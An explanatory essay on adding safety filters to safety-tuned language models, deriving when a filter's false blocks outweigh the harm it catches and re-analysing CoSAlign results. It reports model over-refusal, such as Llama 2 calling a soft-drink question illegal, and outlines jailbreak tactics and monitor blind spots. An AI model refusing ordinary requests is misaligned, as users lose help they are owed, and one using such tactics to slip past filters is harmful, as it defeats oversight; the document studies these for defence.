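# Adding Inference-Time Safety Filters to Safety-Tuned Language Models: Helpfulness, Cost and Oracle Upper Bounds

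## Training a model to be safe and checking its answers afterwards

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Developers who offer one to the public usually want it to help with most requests but withhold some content, such as instructions for building a weapon. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples to change its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Or they can leave the weights unchanged and run a filter that labels requests or answers safe or unsafe while the system is in use. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026) notes that many deployed systems do both.

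*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) describes a test case in which a publisher serving Arab and Islamic regions uses a model to draft fiction and wants no alcoholic drinks in the stories. The publisher puts this written rule, called a safety config, in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every request. When a user asked for a story about a character who opens a bar, a model with the rule and five worked examples in its prompt wrote about a cosy place serving cold beer and wine. A second model, which the researchers had fine-tuned to follow safety configs, wrote about a bar serving juice, coffee and tea.

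Suppose the publisher adds a filter that labels each story before the user sees it. A good filter flags the beer story, so the user gets a refusal instead, and lets the juice story through. A cruder filter might also block the juice story because it contains the word "bar", even though that story is what the publisher asked for.

The filter can do good or damage, and how much of each depends on the model whose answers it checks. The first question is whether it adds anything to a model already trained on the same rules. If it does, the second is whether the harm it removes justifies the good answers it blocks and the computing it uses. The third is how much a perfect filter could add, because if that is very little, there is not much point in building a better one.

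### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the developer collects requests and writes or selects a target answer for each. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model gives those targets a higher probability. For a request x with target answer y, the quantity to minimise is

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

averaged over all the examples, where θ stands for the weights. The model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the log-probability of a whole answer is a sum over its tokens. Each training step makes the next token of the target a little more likely, given the request and the tokens before it.

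Safety training typically teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones usefully. The mix of training examples matters a good deal. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta describes combining ordinary helpful examples with adversarial prompts, which people wrote to draw out harmful answers, and borderline prompts, which resemble the adversarial ones but deserve a proper reply. Meta's smaller models needed a larger share of safety data than its bigger ones to reach comparable safety.

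SFT has a gap because it trains the model only on good answers. The beer story does not appear in the formula, so its probability falls only as a side effect of raising the probability of other stories.

### Preference optimisation

Preference optimisation fills that gap by supplying bad answers as well. Each training example holds a request x, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a dispreferred answer $y_l$. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model to predict which answer people prefer and then trains the language model to earn high reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly. Their method, DPO, minimises the average over all pairs of

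$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{ref}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the model after SFT. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. Each fraction measures how much more likely an answer has become since DPO began.

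At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, with β at 0.1, the expression in the large brackets becomes about 0.14 and the loss falls to about 0.63. Pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round get more weight in each update than pairs it already ranks correctly.

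The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so DPO can reduce it by making the bad answer less likely, which SFT has no direct way to do. In the publisher's case, the juice story can be the preferred answer in a pair and the beer story the dispreferred one.

Someone still has to decide which answer is better, and the more helpful answer is sometimes the less safe one. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed plan would be more helpful but a refusal would be safer, so annotators ranked the two qualities separately. Zhang and colleagues instead combined them into one penalty, which is large for disallowed content, medium for failing to address the request, and small for each category of risky but allowed content. In each pair, the preferred answer has the smaller penalty and never contains disallowed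 content. A refusal therefore ranks above an answer with disallowed content, such as the beer story, but below an allowed answer that addresses the request, such as the juice story.

### Why a trained model still makes mistakes

Both methods shift the probabilities of answers rather than giving the model a rule to check before it writes, so a request unlike the training examples may still draw an unsafe answer. In Llama 3, safety training in English did not carry over readily to other languages, and Meta's testers got harmful output by presenting requests as hypothetical, mixing languages in one conversation, and starting with something innocent and escalating. Such deliberate attacks are called jailbreaks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give jailbreaks as the main reason to monitor requests as well as train the model to refuse harmful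 ones, because they consider current training not robust enough alone.

Safety-trained models also refuse harmless requests, usually ones that superficially resemble harmful ones. This is called over-refusal. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked Meta's Llama 2 chat model where to buy a can of coke. The model replied that the question contained "a harmful and illegal request", apparently mistaking the soft drink for cocaine. The researchers attribute such failures to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts too strongly to particular words.

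Later work suggests that alarming words are only part of the problem. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, took harmful requests from a training set and removed only the harmful intent. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally and securely. They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused requests. Before training, the model refused under 4% of the cleaned-up requests. After SFT on harmful requests and refusals alone, it refused all of them. When ordinary helpful examples were added, with a weight of 0.8 against 0.2 for the refusals, it still refused 71% of them and 45% of loose paraphrases. The model seems to have tied refusal to everything in the harmful examples, including their harmless parts. The set-up is extreme, so the percentages are a poor guide to commercial models,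 but it does isolate the mechanism.

One might expect the problem to vanish if the training set included the harmless lookalikes with correct, helpful targets. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, explain why it may not. For a lookalike request x with a refusal y′ and a helpful answer y, they track the margin

$$m = \log p_\theta(y' \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

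which grows as refusal becomes more attractive relative to helping. A small training step of size η on the harmful examples changes this margin by roughly $\eta\langle g' - g,\ \bar g\rangle$. Here $\bar g$ is the combined gradient of the harmful examples (the direction in which they push the weights), while g′ and g are the gradients that the refusal and the helpful answer would produce. In Llama 2 7B, $\bar g$ lined up more closely with g′ than with g. Each lesson in refusing harmful requests thus tends to make refusing the lookalike more likely as well, and the lookalike's own correct example has to undo the damage. These gradient measurements come from one small model released in 2023, and the size of the effect in current systems is an open question.

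Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found almost no correlation across 21 open-weight models between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it answered harmful ones unsafely. One model refused about 41% of harmless requests on a benchmark and still answered about 12% of the toxic ones unsafely. A model's refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to how much harm is left for a filter to catch.

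### Generate, label, replace

A safety cascade puts a filter behind the model and works in the following order.

1. The model generates an answer y to the request x.
2. The filter labels that answer safe or unsafe.
3. The system shows y if the label is safe, and otherwise replaces it, usually with a refusal.

When labelling answers, a filter can miss an unsafe one or block a good one. Many filters compare a score with a threshold, which an operator can adjust to make the filter stricter. A stricter filter catches more harmful answers but generally blocks more good ones too. As Ball and Haupt mention, a filter is also practical because the operator can update it when the policy changes and leave the model as it is.

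This pipeline cannot fix over-refusal. If the model refuses to say where to buy a can of coke, the filter passes the refusal on because it is harmless. The filter can only replace an answer with a refusal, which is less helpful, so any gain has to come from removing harm.

The filter in this pipeline is an output filter. An input filter reads the request before the model answers, which can save the computation of generating an answer, but it has to judge what the answer might be. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America. The question is safe, but the reply "Go to the zoo, steal one" is not, and only a check on the output can catch it. An input filter also can't rely much on topic alone, because a subject like cyber abuse covers both attacks and defensive work. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an input filter, therefore specifies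 both the legitimate uses to preserve and the harmful ones to block before generating any training data.

A filter that reads only the answer can also miss harmful content. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes attackers who got a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". The answer looks innocent without the request, so Anthropic used an exchange classifier, a filter that reads both together.

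### Two meanings of "cascade"

The word "cascade" has two uses in this literature. Zhang and colleagues use it for the whole pipeline of model, filter and replacement. The abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper behind Anthropic's exchange classifier, uses "two-stage classifier cascade" for a filter in which a lightweight checker screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to one that uses more compute. Here "safety cascade" means the whole pipeline, and "multi-stage filter" means a filter made of several checkers. A multi-stage filter can do the labelling in a safety cascade.

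Kramár and colleagues define a multi-stage filter that first scores each request with a checker that needs little compute. The filter passes requests that score at or below a lower threshold and flags those that score at or above an upper one. Only requests with uncertain scores in between go to a language model for a second decision. Anthropic's arrangement is slightly different because it sends everything the first checker flags to the second. A false alarm at the first stage then uses some extra compute, but the user sees a refusal only if the second stage also flags the request.

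### Filters and judges

Several kinds of checker can serve as the filter. A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to classify content. Inan and colleagues made theirs by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on about 14,000 labelled prompts and responses. It takes a written list of forbidden categories and outputs "safe" or "unsafe", followed by any categories violated. In a self-filter, the model that wrote the answer also labels it, under separate instructions. This removes the need for a second model, but the filter may well share the blind spots that produced a bad answer.

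An activation probe is much smaller than either. It uses the internal states that the model already computes while processing text. The simplest probes take a weighted sum of those numbers at each token and average the results. Because the probe's own arithmetic is the only extra computation, probes are well suited to be the first stage of a multi-stage filter.

A judge is the model or person whose labels are used to score an experiment. It may use the same kind of language model as a filter, but its labels determine what counts as an error and do not change what a user sees. Zhang and colleagues scored each answer separately for helpfulness, from 0 to 1, and for safety under the config in force, as +1 or −1. They multiplied the two scores, so safe help raises the combined score and unsafe help lowers it. An oracle filter uses the judge's own safety labels, so it makes no errors that the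 experiment can measure.

The choice of judge therefore matters. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models from different families label the same responses. The two sets of labels gave similar refusal rates for harmless requests but differed substantially on harmful compliance.

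## When adding a safety filter raises the combined score

Zhang and colleagues call their combined measure the CoSA-Score, after Controllable Safety Alignment. With $h_i$ for the helpfulness of response i (0 to 1) and $f_i$ for its safety label (+1 or −1), the score over n responses is

$$\text{CoSA-Score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i f_i.$$

The formula in their paper adds up the products for all the prompts under a config and averages only across configs. Their human-written test has 40 prompts per config, so this formula could give a score as high as 40. Their reported scores are all below 1, so they must be averaged over prompts as well. In *Beyond Static Alignment*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2026) write the score as a plain average that ranges from −1 to 1.

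A refusal has a helpfulness of 0, so it scores 0 whatever its safety label. In the publisher's case, a fully helpful juice story scores +1 and an equally helpful beer story scores −1. A model that writes one of each averages 0, the same as a model that refuses both requests.

A very helpful model can therefore score lower than one that refuses everything. Si and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts. Its responses averaged 0.81 for helpfulness, but only 31% were safe, and its CoSA-Score was −0.40.

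The highest possible score also depends on the prompts. Zhang and colleagues deliberately included some that ask only for disallowed content, where refusing may be the best response. Even a model that made no mistakes would then score below 1, and scores are comparable only if the mix of prompts is similar.

### How much help one harmful answer cancels

In the CoSA-Score, one unsafe answer cancels exactly one equally helpful safe answer. That may be about right for the publisher, since an editor can remove a mention of beer from a story. It is hard to defend for weapon instructions, because one helpful safe answer doesn't make up for the harm that working instructions could cause.

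The score also penalizes harmful replies in proportion to their helpfulness. This is reasonable for weapon instructions, which are less dangerous when they are vague. But an abusive reply that ignores the user's request has a helpfulness of 0, so it receives no penalty even though it may well violate the config.

A harm weight, λ, deals with the first of these problems. Let S be the average helpfulness that safe answers contribute, with every other response counted as zero, and let U be the corresponding figure for unsafe answers. The weighted score is

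$$S - \lambda U.$$

The CoSA-Score is the case λ = 1. At λ = 10, one fully helpful unsafe answer cancels ten fully helpful safe ones.

The choice of λ can reverse a published ranking. Si and colleagues compared two settings of their model, PACT, one that refused requests involving critical risks and one that steered the user towards safer information. Steering raised the share of unsafe responses from 1.6% to 4.1%, but it also raised average helpfulness from 0.169 to 0.259 and the CoSA-Score from 0.140 to 0.201. Since average helpfulness is S + U and the CoSA-Score is S − U, these figures imply that S rose from about 0.155 to 0.230 and U doubled from about 0.015 to 0.029. Steering therefore scores higher than refusal at λ = 1 but lower once λ exceeds roughly 5.

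Few operators could state their λ, but medicine has an indirect way of finding it. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, but not if it were lower. This threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because 80% divided by 20% is 4.

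An operator can answer the same kind of question about a filter. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being unsafe and would be equally helpful either way. Blocking it avoids an expected harm of λp and gives up expected help of 1 − p. If p is the point at which the operator is indifferent, then

$$\lambda = \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

Setting λ = 1 means blocking only answers that are more likely than not to be unsafe. Someone who would block a suspected weapon recipe once the probability that it is unsafe reaches 1% is using λ = 99.

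A single λ still treats all unsafe answers of equal helpfulness as equally bad. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous scientific requests, instead rates each request's severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies that by a rating of how practical the answer is and how much new risk it adds. A refusal scores zero, and the worst possible answer scores twenty times as high as the mildest answer that is not a refusal. An operator could similarly use a different λ for each category of harm.

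### The break-even condition

A filter makes two kinds of change to the score. It blocks a share c of the unsafe help, which is the catch rate, and a share b of the safe help, which is the false-block rate. These equal the shares of answers blocked if the filter is no more likely to block a very helpful answer than a slightly helpful one. Every blocked answer becomes a refusal and scores 0, so the score with the filter is

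$$(1-b)S - \lambda(1-c)U.$$

Subtracting the original score, S − λU, leaves a change of

$$\lambda cU - bS.$$

The filter raises the score when the harm it removes, λcU, is larger than the help it destroys, bS. Dividing both by cS gives the break-even condition:

$$\frac{b}{c} < \lambda\frac{U}{S}.$$

The left side describes the filter's errors. The right side depends on the model and on how much weight the operator gives to harm. Safety training aims to lower U and, if it also reduces over-refusal, to raise S. Both changes make the right side smaller, so a filter that raised the combined score before training may not raise it afterwards.

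An invented example shows the size of the effect. A filter catches 50% of unsafe help and blocks 10% of safe help. Out of 1,000 requests, an untuned model gives 400 safe answers and 200 unsafe ones. All 600 are fully helpful, and the other 400 responses score zero. A tuned model gives 520 safe answers and 50 unsafe ones.

| System | Safe help | Unsafe help | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
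| Untuned model | 400 | 200 | 200 | −200 |
| Untuned model with filter | 360 | 100 | 260 | 60 |
| Tuned model | 520 | 50 | 470 | 370 |
| Tuned model with filter | 468 | 25 | 443 | 393 |

On the untuned model, the filter removes 100 unsafe answers and 40 good ones, so the score at λ = 1 rises by 60. On the tuned model, it removes 25 unsafe answers and 52 good ones, so the score falls by 27. The filter raises the score only if λ exceeds 0.4 for the untuned model and 52/25, or about 2.1, for the tuned model.

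With a catch rate of 50% and λ at 1, adding a filter raises the untuned model's combined score if the false-block rate is below 25%. For the tuned model, the limit is about 4.8%.

The operator may be able to adjust the filter rather than remove it. Suppose a higher threshold lowers the catch rate to 30% and the false-block rate to 2%. On the tuned model, the filter leaves about 510 units of safe help and 35 of unsafe help, for a score of about 475, slightly above the 470 without a filter. In general, the threshold needs to be higher for a better model.

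### Why most blocks can be mistakes

The tuned model's problem is a case of the base-rate effect. When few answers are unsafe, even a small false-block rate applied to the many safe ones can produce more blocks than the filter's correct catches. The share of blocks that are correct is the filter's precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{cU}{cU+bS}.$$

In the invented example, precision falls from 71% on the untuned model to 32% on the tuned one, although b and c stay the same. The break-even condition is equivalent to a precision above 1/(1 + λ), so more than half of the blocks must be correct at λ = 1 and more than one in ten at λ = 9.

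Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) collected 41,944 responses from seven open-weight models for *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. About half of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 3.66% of the responses were harmful. This rate ranged from 1.5% for one Qwen model to 6.2% for one Gemma model.

An ordinary guard model has low precision when harmful responses are this rare. On the test data, the off-the-shelf Llama Guard 3 caught 45% of the harmful responses, but only 17% of the responses it flagged were harmful, which implies a false-block rate of about 8%. With the same catch rate and false-block rate, its precision would be about 85% on a benchmark with equal numbers of safe and harmful responses.

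After Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned the guard on responses from the same seven models, it caught 88% of the harmful ones with a precision of 75%. A filter can therefore be useful even when the base rate is low. However, the break-even condition depends on precision among helpful answers, which could differ from these figures because some of the safe responses were presumably refusals, and blocking a refusal doesn't reduce helpfulness.

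Much rarer harms require a far lower false-block rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which concerns defences against deception rather than chat filters, gives a hypothetical case where one interaction in 1,000 is an attack. A defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts only 0.1% of harmless interactions has a precision of 47%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how burdensome the interruption is. A phone call to confirm a large bank transfer is a minor nuisance compared with losing the money.

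### Setting a limit on harm instead

Some operators will want to set a limit on harm and maximize helpfulness within it, rather than weigh one against the other. Safe RLHF, the training method of Dai and colleagues, works this way. It uses a reward model to score helpfulness and a separate cost model to score harm, with positive scores for harmful responses and negative scores for harmless ones.

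Ideally every possible response would have a cost of zero or less, but training can't readily guarantee that. Dai and colleagues therefore limit the average. Their method maximises the average reward $J_R$ subject to

$$J_C = \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] + d \le 0,$$

where a larger d makes the limit stricter. To train the model, they convert the problem to

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\,[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda J_C(\theta)]$$

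and update the model's weights θ and the multiplier λ in turn. The multiplier grows while the model exceeds the limit and shrinks when the model is within it.

This λ looks like the harm weight, but in Safe RLHF the developer chooses the limit on harm and training finds a λ that enforces it. An operator who uses a harm weight chooses λ directly and accepts whatever amount of harm comes with the best score.

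The two approaches can lead to different decisions about the same filter. Suppose the operator of the tuned model allows at most 30 units of unsafe help per 1,000 requests. The model produces 50 without the filter and 25 with it, so the operator needs the filter even though it lowers the score at λ = 1. If the limit were 60, the model would meet it without the filter, and adding the filter would discard 52 good answers even though the limit doesn't require it.

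Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, point out that a limit on average harm gives little control over very rare but very serious harms, because one catastrophe can affect an average as much as many trivial breaches. They propose training with risk measures that give bad outcomes extra weight. The weighted score S − λU also gives little control over rare, serious harms, since U is an average.

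A Pareto comparison doesn't require a harm weight or a limit. One system is Pareto-better than another if it gives at least as much safe help and no more unsafe help, and is strictly better on at least one. In the invented example, the tuned model without a filter gives 520 units of safe help and 50 of unsafe help, while the untuned model with the filter gives 360 and 100, so tuning beats filtering at any harm weight.

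However, the comparison cannot settle whether to add the filter to the tuned model. Any filter that replaces some unsafe answers and some safe ones with refusals lowers both unsafe and safe help, so it is neither Pareto-better nor Pareto-worse than no filter. The operator has to use a harm weight or a limit to decide.

Pareto-style reasoning is more useful for choosing between filters. In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett compare classifiers when error costs and base rates are uncertain. They plot each classifier's catch rate against its false-alarm rate and draw the outer boundary around the points. A filter inside the boundary is never the best choice, whatever the harm weight or base rate, so an operator can discard it before deciding on λ.

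### Whether the filter's error rates stay the same

In the invented example, the filter had a 50% catch rate and a 10% false-block rate on both models. In practice, both rates depend on the text it filters.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of the violations in one curated set, with a false-block rate of 9%. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material that an AI agent reads, it caught 54%, with a false-block rate of 10%. The ratio b/c was therefore 0.11 on the curated set and 0.19 on AgentDojo. For a model with a U/S of 0.1 and an operator with a λ of 1.5, the guard would pass the break-even test with the error rates from the curated set but fail with those from AgentDojo.

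*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) varied the model that wrote the responses rather than the kind of violation. Llama Guard 3's F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and catch rate, was 91.2 on responses from Starling but 60.0 on responses from Llama 2. Most of the other guards also did worst on Llama 2.

F1 includes precision, which falls when harmful answers are scarce. If the cautious Llama 2 gave fewer harmful answers, F1 would have dropped even with b and c unchanged. Its harmful answers may also have been harder to recognise. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones.

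Doctors call a similar problem the spectrum effect. A test developed in a high-risk population typically catches a smaller share of cases in a low-risk one, but also gives fewer false alarms among healthy people (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016, *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*). If safety training works like a move to a lower-risk population, c and b would both fall, and b/c could rise or fall. The analogy is loose, because training changes the answers themselves rather than selecting a different group of patients. An operator would still do better to measure both rates on the tuned model's own answers than to copy them from a benchmark.

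### When the model and the filter share blind spots

The filter's relevant catch rate is the share it blocks of the unsafe answers that remain after safety training. This rate stays at 50% only if training removes the same fraction of the answers the filter would have caught as of those it would have missed.

Suppose 120 of the untuned model's 200 unsafe answers are blatant and 80 are subtle. The filter catches 70% of the blatant ones (84) and 20% of the subtle ones (16), or half of the total. If training removes three quarters of each kind, 30 blatant and 20 subtle answers remain. The filter catches 21 and 4 of them, so its catch rate is still 50%.

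Training may instead work best on blatant cases, leaving 10 blatant answers and 40 subtle ones. The filter then catches 7 of the blatant answers and 8 of the subtle ones, so its catch rate falls to 30%, even though the filter and the total number of unsafe answers are unchanged. With the false-block rate still at 10%, the tuned model's score with the filter is 433 rather than 443, and the filter is worth adding only if λ exceeds about 3.5 rather than 2.1.

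The reverse can happen too. If training left 40 blatant answers and 10 subtle ones, the filter would catch 60% of the 50. Developers can also aim for this by training a model with a particular filter in mind.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for the general case. If one safeguard fails on a share $p_1$ of inputs and another on a share $p_2$, the share on which both fail is

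$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. It applies to two safeguards that face the same input, so it fits a filter that reads requests better than one that reads answers.

If a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of harmful requests, an input filter misses 50% of harmful requests, and these failures are independent, then 5% of harmful requests pass the filter and get an unsafe answer. If the failures have a correlation of 0.2, this rises to 8%. The filter still catches half of all harmful requests, but only a fifth of those the model would answer unsafely. At a correlation of one third, it catches none of the requests the model would answer unsafely.

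For a safer model, an even smaller correlation makes the filter useless. If the model gives unsafe answers to only 2% of harmful requests, a correlation of about 0.14 is enough. But Alotaibi and Ahmed note that a second safeguard still reduces harm whenever it blocks anything the first lets through, so a moderate correlation shrinks the benefit without removing it.

The more safeguards a system has, the more it matters whether their failures are correlated. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, this happens 10% of the time, and the last nine techniques add no protection.

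There is direct evidence that models and filters share blind spots. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested seven monitors that judge harmful requests before the model answers. Every monitor caught requests the model refused more often than requests it answered, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. In the most extreme comparison, Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of the refused requests and 4% of the answered ones. A catch rate averaged over all harmful requests would hide this gap because it counts requests the model would have refused anyway. The gap may be smaller for output filters, which have more information because they read the finished answer.

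A filter built on a language model may be especially prone to repeating another language model's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree even when both are wrong, and more so when they are accurate or share characteristics. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as capability increases. This is most obviously a concern for self-filters. A stronger guard should make fewer errors than the one it replaces, but its remaining errors may coincide more often with the model's own.

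A classifier's blind spots can also distort the measurements. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) used the same classifier as both filter and judge in one experiment, and acknowledges the bias. If such a classifier recognises only 25 of 50 unsafe answers, it blocks those 25 and counts the other 25 as safe and helpful. The measured catch rate is then 100%, and S is too high.

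A filter that makes different mistakes from the existing safeguards may therefore be worth more than a more accurate one. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checkers on actions proposed by AI agents, such as commands that delete files. The test included 560 actions that a checker should block. Two language-model checkers each missed 10.5% of these, and 5.2% were missed by both. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed only 1.1%. When one checker missed an action, the other caught it only about half the time.

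Yang also tried a list of 174 text-matching rules, which alone missed 13.4% of the actions. Together with one of the language-model checkers, the rules missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if the two missed actions independently. The rules had some advantage because their developers had tuned them on part of the test data. On an outside set they missed 53%, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

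## An experiment with fine-tuning alone, with a self-filter and with an oracle

Zhang and colleagues tested one fine-tuned model without a filter, with itself as the filter, and with an oracle filter, using the same prompts and judge each time. They published each system's shares of good and bad answers, which is enough to calculate the filter's catch rate and false-block rate on the fine-tuned model's own answers. The main models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, date from 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems.

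### How CoSAlign builds its training data

The researchers' training method, CoSAlign, is meant to make a single model follow many different safety configs. An organisation writes a config, the model's provider reviews it and edits it if necessary, and the organisation's users then get a version of the model with that config fixed in place. The model therefore has to follow rules written after its training ended.

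To build a list of risks, the researchers first grouped their training prompts by topic, had a language model summarise the largest groups, and edited the summaries into eight categories, such as violence, privacy violations, and financial crime and theft. Each training config allows some categories and forbids the others. Eight categories give 256 combinations, and ten wording templates turn these into 2,560 written configs.

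The prompts, about 40,000 of them, came from two public collections, BeaverTails and WildGuard. The researchers paired each prompt with four configs, some allowing everything risky in the prompt and others allowing only part of it or none. Because the right response depends on the config, a model can't do well by considering the prompt alone.

The answers came from GPT-4o and a copy of it fine-tuned to refuse much less. GPT-4o then listed the risk categories present in each answer and recorded whether the answer addressed the request. Each allowed category adds 0.1 to an answer's penalty, each disallowed category adds 3, and failing to address the request adds 1.

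In one training example, the config allows only financial crime, and the user asks how to steal someone's identity. An answer with working instructions gets a penalty of 0.1 for financial crime, which is allowed, and 3 for a privacy violation, which is not, for a total of 3.1. A refusal gets a penalty of 1, so it becomes the preferred answer in the pair. If the config had also allowed privacy violations, the instructions would have had a penalty of 0.2 and ranked above the refusal.

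This process produced 122,000 preference pairs. The researchers used the preferred answers for SFT and then the full pairs for DPO. After SFT alone, 47.5% of Llama's answers were helpful and safe, but 17.2% were helpful and unsafe. DPO, which also trains on the rejected answers, raised the helpful and safe share to 52.0% and cut the helpful and unsafe share to 5.2%.

Llama's average on four general benchmarks fell slightly, from 75.2 to 74.3, while its average on four ordinary safety benchmarks stayed at 98.7.

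### The two test sets and their judges

The larger test set, CoSAlign-Test, has eight configs with 400 prompts each. Five configs, which Zhang and colleagues call "seen", use only risk categories from the training data. The three "unseen" configs allow drugs, sexual content or weapons, which the researchers kept out of training.

All 3,200 prompts come from BeaverTails, a dataset of requests likely to provoke harmful answers. Under the seen configs, about 38% of the prompts ask for allowed content, 45% for disallowed content and 17% for a mixture. Ordinary traffic would contain far fewer disallowed requests, so a filter would have less to catch.

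GPT-4o rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 5, with instructions to ignore ethical implications, and the researchers divided the rating by 5. To judge safety, GPT-4o listed the risk categories in the answer, and the answer counted as safe if the config allowed all of them. The filters worked from the same instructions, so a filter's "error" means a disagreement with GPT-4o.

GPT-4o, the judge in this test, also wrote and labelled the training answers. CoSAlign therefore trained Llama towards GPT-4o's harm labels, which probably gives the fine-tuned model an advantage over the untuned ones here. This advantage matters less when comparing the fine-tuned model with and without a filter, because the same model wrote the answers in both cases.

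CoSApien, the smaller set, has 200 human-written prompts. Two professional red-teamers, whose job is to provoke models into misbehaving, drafted ten scenarios, which the team narrowed to five with 40 prompts each. The five scenarios include the publisher, a game studio and a public prosecutor's office. Their rules are more specific than risk categories. The game studio, for example, allows blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. One human annotator judged all the answers, which keeps the standard consistent but doesn't show how often a second person would have disagreed.

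### The fine-tuned model with and without a filter

The central results all come from testing Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's safety-trained chat model, on CoSAlign-Test after further training with CoSAlign.

| Configs | System | CoSA-Score | Helpful and safe | Helpful and unsafe |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seen | Fine-tuned model alone | 0.408 | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| Seen | With self-filter | 0.368 | 45.5% | 3.0% |
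| Seen | With oracle filter | 0.454 | 52.0% | 0.0% |
| Unseen | Fine-tuned model alone | 0.293 | 42.8% | 8.0% |
| Unseen | With self-filter | 0.274 | 36.6% | 4.0% |
| Unseen | With oracle filter | 0.364 | 42.8% | 0.0% |

The self-filter lowered the score on both kinds of config, while the oracle raised it. The first version of the paper, which Zhang and colleagues posted in October 2024, has no filtered results for the fine-tuned model. The ICLR 2025 version includes them in a table, but the researchers do not discuss them in the text. The catch rates, false-block rates and harm weights below are therefore calculated from that table.

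On seen configs, the self-filter cut the share of answers that were helpful but unsafe from 5.2% to 3.0%, a catch rate of about 42%. It also cut the share that were helpful and safe from 52.0% to 45.5%, a false-block rate of 12.5%. Over the 2,000 prompts, it removed about 130 good answers and 44 harmful ones. That is roughly three good answers for each harmful one, so the filter is worth adding only if λ is about 3 or more.

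On unseen configurations, the catch rate was 50% and the false-block rate about 14.5%. The filter removed about 48 harmful answers and 74 good ones from 1,200 responses, and its break-even λ fell to about 1.6.

These calculations treat every helpful answer as equally helpful, which seems nearly right based on the published scores. An oracle filter removes all the unsafe help and none of the safe help, so its score of 0.454 on seen configs is S. Subtracting the unfiltered score of 0.408 from S gives a U of 0.046. Dividing S by the share of answers that are helpful and safe gives them an average helpfulness of about 0.87, and the same calculation with U gives about 0.88 for the helpful but unsafe answers.

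The break-even λ is lower on unseen configs because a larger share of the model's helpful answers were unsafe there. It produced about 19 helpful and unsafe answers for every 100 helpful and safe ones, compared with about 10 on seen configs. The ratio of false-block rate to catch rate was almost the same in both cases, at about 0.30 and 0.29.

With the same catch rates, the filter would have broken even at λ = 1 if its false-block rate had been about 4% on seen configs or 9% on unseen ones. Its actual false-block rate on seen configs was three times the break-even rate.

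Sampling error does not change the conclusion at λ = 1. If the prompts are independent, the 95% interval for the break-even λ is about 2.2 to 3.9 on seen configs and about 1.2 to 2.1 on unseen ones. The uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than this, because the same prompts seem to recur under several configs.

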